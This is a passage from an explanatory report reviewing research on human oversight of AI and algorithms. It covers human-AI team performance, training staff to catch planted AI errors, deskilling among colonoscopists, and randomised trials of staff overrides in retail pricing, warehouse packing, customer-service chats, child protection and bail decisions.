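An organisation also needs to know whether its staff add anything when the AI works normally. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

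Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both:

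| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People's overrides added a net 17 correct answers per 100 to the AI's bird classifications and removed a net 4 per 100 from its judgements of hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, training staff in the underlying work may improve oversight more than training them to use the software.

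The three researchers have since automated the analysis, using AI agents to find studies and extract results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. This deficit is larger than the earlier review's, but that doesn't show that teamwork has got worse, since the two reviews cover different tasks and systems.

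Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although they had made no significant difference in the 2024 review. Both results are exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that only controlled experiments can establish the cause.

These averages are a reason to doubt that people should review every output of an AI that outperforms them, but they don't justify removing people altogether, because an average over an AI's normal performance leaves out the times it breaks down. In the heart-sound study, the physicians made the results worse in the first block and much better in the last.

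### Training staff to catch errors

Courses on the limits of AI are a common remedy, and some laws require training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the doctors.

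Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Three of the six cases contained planted errors. If these errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases that contained them by an average of about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

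Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from AI errors. The trial had no untrained group, so its results do not establish whether the training helped at all. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The trial's abstract also does not state how long after the course the doctors were tested, so it is unclear how long any benefit lasts.

Related trials also lack an untrained comparison group. Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered a trial in which every doctor first completes at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating its output. It compares doctors who have access to the AI with doctors who don't. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* likewise describes a trial of 60 doctors who had all had training. Such trials can help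 a hospital decide whether to buy the tool, but they don't measure whether the training is worth paying for.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* suggests that such courses may need to teach people to judge whether AI has improved their answers. It compared the diagnostic accuracy of 185 medical students before and after they used AI. 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their answers but apparently not whether the change was for the better.

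A useful trial would randomly assign staff to receive the training or not, plant errors in their normal work, and test them soon after the training and again some months later. It would also have to count the correct outputs they reject. Otherwise, training that only made staff more suspicious would look like a success, because they would catch more errors by rejecting more outputs.

Organisations can plant errors without waiting for such a trial. Neely recommends measuring how often reviewers catch them and setting thresholds at which the AI must defer to a person. This takes more than a handful of errors, because a team that catches 15 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

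The proportion of errors also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the Pakistani trial, half of the altered set was wrong. A reviewer who meets one error in 500 outputs has much less reason to stay alert, so catch rates may well be higher in the laboratory than in everyday work. A deployer would learn more from planting occasional errors over several months than from a single test day.

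Planted errors might also train reviewers, because the organisation knows the right answer and can tell them immediately. Jones and colleagues found that people needed this kind of feedback to distinguish a good adviser from a bad one. But their participants learned whether to trust a chatbot in general, which is easier than learning to recognise the cases where it goes wrong.

### Loss of skill

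Experiments this short can't measure how a skill fades over months. The best-known study to attempt this is by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who found that Polish colonoscopists' detection of adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points. Zhou (2025) describes the design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four clinics introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

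The fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points and remained significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not change significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Allan Tucker says the endoscopy department had major changes midway through the study. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. She also finds it unclear whether all the later patients were randomly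 assigned to have no AI.

The share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change alone should have raised the rate and can't explain the drop in detection.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose it in three months and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less what the AI does reliably and turn their attention to other tasks. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but it matters to the hospital because a reminder might correct a habit, while a lost skill needs practice.

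In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own work as generating hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. Mori also co-wrote the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, which found no significant loss. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone.

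If that is right, the Norwegian result is the better guide for a hospital that plans to stop using its AI, and the Polish result is the better guide for one whose AI is unavailable for an afternoon. Temporary outages are more common than planned withdrawals, and they give staff no time to readjust.

Pedersen and colleagues found no consistent change among individual doctors either. Of the six experienced doctors, three detected more after the AI period than before it and three detected less. The paper also discusses a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after clinics introduced the software. However, doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

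Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Separate audits are worth adopting whether or not AI causes deskilling, since a combined figure would hide any loss of skill until the system failed. But patients treated in AI-off sessions might do worse, since Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Practising on simulated cases, which the letter also suggests, would avoid that risk.

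### What short experiments leave out

The doctors in the Pakistani trial worked with the AI for 75 minutes, and Jones and colleagues' participants had five conversations of up to five minutes each. A claims assessor may check thousands of outputs from one system. Over that many cases, she could learn where it tends to make mistakes, or she could stop checking for them. An experiment that ends after 40 cases can't show which will happen.

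Participants also have different reasons to be careful than staff at work. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks. They warn that pay, rather than the stakes of the decision, can become the main motive. Many of the studies mentioned only a flat payment, so a participant earned the same for a careless answer as for a careful one. Pay is less of a worry in the experiments with doctors and radiologists, but these participants too faced no patient or supervisor.

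Real consequences do not necessarily make people better at catching errors. Tucker points out that a doctor who might have to defend overruling the AI could find it safer to agree with it, much like an operator who fears being blamed for stopping the production line. Laboratory experiments seldom reproduce this fear of blame.

Experts at work do not always follow a score as readily as participants in an experiment follow advice. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but on average a more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation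 letters, and the university had told them to treat the score as a rough signal. The result shows that a score can have little influence on the person reading it. It can't show that the officers would catch an AI's errors, because there is no objectively correct admissions decision.

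## Randomised trials of staff discretion at work

An organisation can measure the value of staff overrides by blocking some at random and comparing the results. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such trials at Zalando, a large online fashion shop in Europe. Three of the four authors worked at Zalando, so they were evaluating their own employer's system, though not all of the results favour the algorithm.

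### Blocking price changes at Zalando

Zalando's pricing algorithm sets a discount of 0% to 70% for each product in each country and revises it weekly. Category managers, who are each responsible for one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's discount with a deeper one. Pricing managers approve these overrides in batches of up to thousands of products, checking only that the overall level of discount suits the country. Nobody reviews individual overrides, although the prices category managers set accounted for about 15% of revenue.

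Managers may notice a new fashion before it affects the sales data. But they give a product the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm adapts the discount to each market. They also told the researchers that they sometimes distrust the algorithm because they can't see how it works.

To predict whether an override would do well, the firm used forecasts it already had:

1. Forecasting software predicts how many units of a product each country will buy that week at each of 15 discount levels.
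2. The pricing algorithm looks for the most profitable discount, within limits such as a maximum price change per week.
3. A manager proposes a deeper discount.
4. The firm compares the profit margin it expects at the manager's price with the one it expects at the algorithm's price.
5. It ranks all the proposals by this difference and treats the lower half as weak.

In a simplified example, Zalando pays €40 for a jacket and the algorithm prices it at €80, with a forecast of 100 sales a week and a profit of €4,000. A manager proposes €64. If the forecast at that price is 140 sales, profit would fall to 140 × €24, or €3,360, so the override ranks low. A slower-selling jacket has the same cost and prices, but a forecast of 20 sales at €80 and 50 at €64. The manager's price would raise its profit from €800 to €1,200, so this override ranks high.

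The algorithm might itself have priced the slow seller at €64 if its limits had allowed so large a cut in one week. Huelden and colleagues think this is why some overrides help. The limits protect the firm from sudden mistakes by the algorithm, but a manager who knows the product can exceed them when the forecast also supports a bigger cut.

A weakness of the ranking is that it relies on the algorithm's own forecast. If a manager has spotted a trend that the forecast missed, her override may rank low for that reason.

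In a 15-day pilot covering 32,897 products in 12 countries, Zalando blocked only weak overrides because it expected to lose least by blocking those. The researchers randomised groups of similar products instead of individual products, because a discount on one dress can take sales from another. Managers didn't know about the trial and kept proposing discounts as usual.

The main trial covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time, Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. Managers had overridden about 7% of the prices in the trial.

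| Effect of blocking overrides | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, weak overrides only | −65.2% | −60.3% | +236.5% |
| Main trial, all items with an override | −39.4% | −38.1% | −12.7% (not significant) |
| Main trial, items with weak overrides | −26.9% | −20.9% | +10.5% (not significant) |
| Main trial, items with strong overrides | −49.6% | −51.2% | −32.1% |
| Main trial, whole range | −5.5% | −3.7% (not significant) | −3.6% (not significant) |

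Weak overrides clearly lost money in the pilot, but the 237% gain from blocking them is less impressive than it looks because it is a percentage of a small total. With the overrides in place, one half of these items would have made a loss and the other half a profit, and the two partly cancel out.

Blocking every override had no statistically significant effect on profit in the main trial. But for items with an override, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 29% loss to a 4% gain, so a blanket ban probably cost Zalando money. Most of the lost profit came from blocking managers' strong overrides, which had been making the firm a good deal of money.

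The main trial found a gain of only 10.5% for weak overrides, which could be due to chance. The pilot's gain was larger, though the two results should be similar because both concern the lower half of the ranking. Different countries and weeks may explain part of the gap, as may the small total behind the pilot's percentage. Another retailer would be unwise to budget for a gain like the pilot's.

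Both trials also stopped counting profit after about two weeks. Managers often discount products to clear excess stock. If software blocks the discount on a jacket, the jacket may stay unsold and need a bigger discount at the end of the season. Neither trial would have recorded that cost, so both may make blocking look better than it is.

Even so, they suggest a reasonable rule, which is to let strong overrides through and block or question weak ones. It also uses forecasts that many retailers already have.

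### Rules based on products, experience and habits

A simpler rule would depend on the type of product, so it would need no forecast for each override. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a car spare-parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about which products to drop. Overall, their overrides significantly reduced profitability. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature or declining ones.

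This suggests giving merchants discretion over growing products and leaving the rest to the tool. One likely reason merchants do better on growing products is that past sales don't predict demand well when a car model is recent and few of those cars have needed parts yet. The tool is older than today's AI models, and a better forecaster might remove the merchants' advantage, so a retailer would have to check from time to time that this division still works.

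Discretion can also take months to cause harm. For the last four months of 2018, a Chinese pharmacy chain let the managers of ten stores set prices for 48 non-prescription drugs, within a permitted range. Previously, a head-office team had set the prices using revenue-management software. According to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, managers made no significant price changes on average in the first two months. In the next two, they raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7%, and unit sales of those drugs fell by 7.5%.

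The study reports a resulting revenue loss of 28.7%, but selling 7.5% fewer units at a 5.7% higher price should reduce revenue by only about 2%. The way the analysis handles days without sales may explain the difference, so it is safer to trust the direction of the result than its size. The study is also weaker evidence than Zalando's, because the chain chose the stores itself and the researchers had to find similar drugs in the same stores for comparison.

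The managers earned commission on their store's revenue, so they had no incentive to raise prices at the company's expense. They seem to have underestimated how many customers would go elsewhere. Managers who had been with the chain for longer than the median of 80 months made no significant price increases and lost no significant revenue. In follow-up experiments online, participants also set prices too high, especially when they had to click to see information about demand. Practice with immediate feedback reduced the error.

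A chain could therefore give pricing discretion to experienced managers first, and show the others how demand responds to price before giving them the same discretion. It should also wait before judging the results. If the chain in this experiment had judged them after eight weeks, it would have concluded that discretion was harmless.

Changing an algorithm's recommendations is sometimes easier than changing how staff respond to them. In Alibaba's warehouses in China, an algorithm told workers which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing. Some workers had a better solution than the algorithm. Others took a larger box because they found the instructions too fiddly, for example when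 the items fit only if each was placed at exactly the right angle.

The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large trial, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

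If staff keep changing a system's output in the same way, it may make sense to build that change into the system. This worked in Alibaba's warehouse, where a bigger box is rarely a serious mistake. Alibaba could tell that the change had helped because it measured packing time as well as overrides. The same approach would be risky where overrides are a safeguard. For example, a lending system tuned to produce whatever its reviewers accept would have fewer overrides but would not necessarily make better loans.

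Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, instead tried to persuade managers to follow its software's price recommendations for clearance sales, which they often ignored. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that showing managers the revenue measure the software was maximising made no significant difference to how often they followed the recommendations. When Zara added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Zara didn't randomise these changes, but they are easy to copy and leave managers free to disagree.

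### Taking over from an AI agent

A conversation with a customer can get worse while a worker decides whether to step in, whereas a price or a packing instruction stays the same. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how workers took over customer chats from an AI agent, using a randomised trial from August 2024 on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The agent, built on a large language model, handled customers' standard problems by itself, while a customer-service worker supervised each chat and could take it over.

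Of the 647 workers in the trial, 302 supervised the agent and 345 handled all their chats themselves. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data were of the standard kind that the agent could take on. Among these, giving workers the agent made chats about 17% shorter and lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week did not change significantly.

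Software monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker if a request was beyond the agent or if the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in without waiting for an alarm. Wang and colleagues compared each chat that the agent had started with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from beginning to end:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Rating | Customers who came back |
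|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a technical problem, worker took over | 44.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Alarm for frustration, worker took over | 8.6% | −0.93 points | +6.0 percentage points |
| Worker took over without an alarm | 12.3% | −0.52 points | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −0.86 points | No significant change |

Workers could successfully take over a chat from the software after a technical failure. These chats took about 19% longer than if a person had handled them from the start, but customers were just as satisfied. Takeovers were much less successful once the software had detected frustration.

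Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timing. Frustration alarms tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already very annoyed, whereas technical alarms and voluntary takeovers came much earlier. Workers also seem to have tried less hard after a frustration alarm. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical alarm, and did less to find out what was wrong or suggest a solution. The researchers think workers held back because they saw little hope of saving these chats.

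That explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't prove it. Taobao randomised which workers had the agent, but not when they took over from it. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, but they could not pair a customer who had become angry at the agent with one who would have become equally angry at a human. Some customers will leave a bad rating whoever helps them. One fewer message is also a small difference in effort.

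Customers whose chats the agent finished alone were no more likely to come back with the same problem, yet they gave ratings almost a full point lower. They apparently disliked dealing with the agent even when it solved their problem. The lower ratings after voluntary takeovers may therefore be partly due to the time customers had already spent with the agent.

Workers' right to take over is less useful if the alarm comes late. A company should record when the first signs of trouble appeared as well as when the worker took over, and encourage workers to step in before the alarm. It could also test the timing explanation directly by making the alarm more sensitive for a random half of chats, but this would interrupt workers more often and reduce the time saving that justified the agent.

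Workers who supervised the agent also got ratings 0.09 points higher on the chats they handled themselves, apparently because they switched away from those chats less often. The gain is small but applies to 94% of the work, and Taobao would have missed it by looking only at the agent's chats. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly.

This makes it harder to decide whether supervising AI should be a separate job. Wang and colleagues expect specialists to notice frustrated customers sooner. But specialists would spend their days with people the agent had already annoyed, and could lose touch with ordinary customer problems. The agent is also more than two years old, and newer ones probably fail less often, which would give specialists even less practice.

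### Full discretion in child protection

A child-protection agency in Colorado left its staff free to ignore an algorithm and tested whether seeing its score helped them. Much of the research on judges and child-welfare screeners relies on existing decision records, so a randomised trial in this field is valuable. Grimon and Mills (2026) describe it in *Better Together?*

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They chose about 30% of the reports. The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The risk was below 0.5% at a score of 1 and about 48% at a score of 20. The algorithm was a fairly simple statistical model that relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

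The workers therefore always had important information that the algorithm lacked, and their training included examples of why this mattered. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, but state law would still require an investigation. Another child might get a high score because of the family's history, even though the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

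The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The team could look up the score for a random set of households, but not for the rest. Grimon and Mills then used hospital records to see which children came to harm. The agency's own records would have been a poor measure, because they partly reflect whom the agency decided to investigate.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). All six kinds became less common, but no single decrease was significant at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial but had not specified how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, so the benefit is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

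Teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have become better at deciding which families not to investigate, since the children they didn't investigate later came to less harm than similar children in the control group (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level). When the score was available, notes from the meetings more often mentioned custody, siblings and what was new in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from searching old records and left them more time to think about the current report.

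An auditor who judged the tool by how closely staff followed it would have called it a failure. But a score can help people even when they decide against it, which is a good reason not to set targets for agreement with an AI.

The agency could instead have required an investigation for every child above a certain score. Grimon and Mills checked whether this would have helped by looking at children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate. When teams could not see the score, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule might well have protected some of them. When teams could see it, the index was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. Workers with the score were already finding most of the children that the rule would have caught, and the rule would have added many investigations.

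Grimon and Mills also argue that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is less certain. The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so they had to simulate that option. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, its simulated results were slightly worse than those of workers with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

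The simulation gave clearer results on who gets investigated. At the same overall investigation rate, the algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the score did. Workers with the score kept these gaps smaller. They also investigated fewer Black children with low scores than workers without the score did, but the trial included only about 170 Black children, so that result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

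### When to limit overrides

Zalando's trials support blocking some overrides and allowing others, at least where decisions are frequent, results arrive quickly and software can estimate what an override will cost. The Colorado trial supports leaving staff free to decide when they have information that they know the algorithm lacks. A deployer can use these conditions to guess which approach suits its own system, then test that guess in a trial.

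A permanent filter might work less well than Zalando's did, because the managers there didn't know that software was discarding their proposals. Once they found out, they might stop looking for good discounts, or learn which proposals get through and make more of those. If the firm blocked all weak overrides, it would also stop learning about them. It could let a random 5% through and compare the profits to check whether the ranking still worked after a change in fashion or in the algorithm.

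A more serious gap in the evidence is that short trials are likely to miss rare disasters. If an algorithm makes a catastrophic error once every two years on average, the chance of one falling within a 13-day trial is about 2%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a failure in which software priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A manager who stopped one such error could make up for years of slightly unprofitable overrides, but a trial in which no such error occurred would measure only the unprofitable overrides. Zalando's managers could not have corrected such a price, because they could only lower prices. However a deployer handles routine overrides, it should give staff a separate, unfiltered way to stop the system in an emergency.

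The trials don't provide much evidence on fairness either. The commercial ones measured profits, packing times and ratings, which can improve on average while some customers get worse treatment. Grimon and Mills estimate that access to the score reduced gaps in child harm between groups by 50% to 80%, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. An organisation worried about discrimination would need a larger trial or combined results from several agencies.

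These trials were also too short to show whether staff lose the skill or motivation to override well. Qi and Wang (2026) model motivation mathematically in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, workers who overestimate an AI put too little effort into each task, and over some range a more capable AI makes the combined result worse. This effect is theoretical, but it would be easy to miss in a two-week trial because workers would not yet have formed a firm opinion of the system.

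The Colorado trial may have accidentally protected its workers' skills, because they could not see the score for many families and so kept practising without it for 17 months. But if the score does prevent injuries, withholding it for practice leaves some families without that protection, just as colonoscopy sessions with the AI switched off leave some patients without its help.

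## Decision records from courts and child welfare

Most workplace trials measure the average effect of letting staff override the software, so they seldom show whether particular people override it well. Courts and child-welfare agencies keep years of records of who decided each case, what the software recommended and, for some cases, what happened next. Researchers can use these records to estimate whose overrides help, although nobody randomised the overrides and many outcomes are missing.

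### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a person charged with a crime waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) examined 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A simple points system, based on age, criminal record and current charges, recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

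The law gives these judges the single aim of releasing most defendants while limiting misconduct before trial (missing a court date or getting arrested again), so they are easier to assess than officials who must balance several goals. Comparing their misconduct rates directly would still be unfair, because a strict judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will see little misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

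Nobody can observe that benchmark directly. If the algorithm would have released a man whom the judge detained, the records don't show how he would have behaved at home. Lenders have the same problem with loans they refuse, and employers with applicants they reject. The researchers got around it with the help of judges who released more people:

1. Judges work in rotation, so those on comparable shifts see similar defendants.
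2. Take all defendants below a certain risk score. Some judges release nearly all of them and others release fewer.
3. Plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those she released.
4. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives the estimated misconduct rate if the court had released the whole group.
5. Repeat this for other risk scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

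By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of them did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 points.

The method also gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if the court had released everyone, compared with an actual rate of 15.9% among the 83% of defendants it did release. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been rearrested, so the judges were, on average, detaining safer people than they released. The 9% is rough because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

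The main result depends heavily on extending the line correctly. If the researchers had ignored the rotation of judges and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge for each score, and assumed the best or the worst about the few remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. This makes the result fairly convincing for this city.

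Most of the judges did worse than the algorithm, but it was itself a mediocre predictor. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal courts and cite accuracy figures of 0.64 to 0.73 for tools used before trial. The figure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a random person who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

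### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode about as often as the others and did not differ significantly from them in experience, gender, race or political party. Judges with a past career in law enforcement were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. This was the only significant difference, and with so many characteristics tested on 62 people, it could easily be chance.

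The two groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither predicted misconduct well. The weaker judges also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often attached conditions about drugs and alcohol. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, and the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and ability to pay.

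The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not change.

A judge counted as "better" if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is loose enough that some judges in the group probably did worse than the algorithm, which may have blurred the differences. The comparisons also do not show that a weaker judge would improve by copying a better judge's habits.

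### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff screen calls about possible child neglect and decide whether to send each report for investigation ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"). Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20 based on county records. In the first version, a score of 18 or more for the risk of a child's removal from home triggered a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

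Until December 2017, a fault caused some database queries to return zero instead of part of a family's history, so some of the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

Staff often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that these investigators never see the score. Their decisions are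 therefore a reasonably independent sign that the screeners were right.

Staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag. They still rejected some mistaken flags, but screened in 57% of them, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. Some of the families flagged by mistake may have needed an investigation for other reasons. Staff clearly corrected overestimates only at the highest scores, where the approval rule applied, so the rule is unlikely to be the main reason they missed overestimates at lower scores. The rule's own effect is unknown because it applied to every flagged report, which left none for comparison.

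The screeners probably didn't know the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that they could look up the family's records themselves and had done the job before the tool existed. Screeners hired later have always had a score, so they may be worse at working without one. The screeners' corrections also didn't fix the fault, which lasted well over a year. A technician who regularly recalculated a sample of old scores might have found it much sooner.

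### Narrower and wider racial gaps

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, used the same county's records to ask what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They simulated a rule that screened in every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the decisions that staff actually made. The county then supplied better data, and the researchers repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, report both sets of results:

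| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Original data: tool alone (simulated) | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Original data: staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Corrected data: staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Corrected data: tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
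| Corrected data: staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff seem to have narrowed the racial gap by looking at the whole case instead of trying to equalise the numbers. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the paper with the same title, gives the example of a worker who thought a prison term from ten years earlier was not relevant to a family's present situation.

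Unlike the bail study, this comparison mixes differences in strictness with differences in judgement. In the corrected data, the tool alone would have screened in about 59% of the Black and white children, while staff screened in about 47%. In the original data, though, the gap between the two groups was smaller with staff whichever cut-off score the researchers chose. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since fairness depends on how many children in each group were in danger.

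Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the tool, object that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared decisions on nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool was introduced, and found that the gap in screening shrank from 11 points to about 8. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where the default was to investigate and staff needed approval to do otherwise. This is some evidence that such a rule can make decisions more even.

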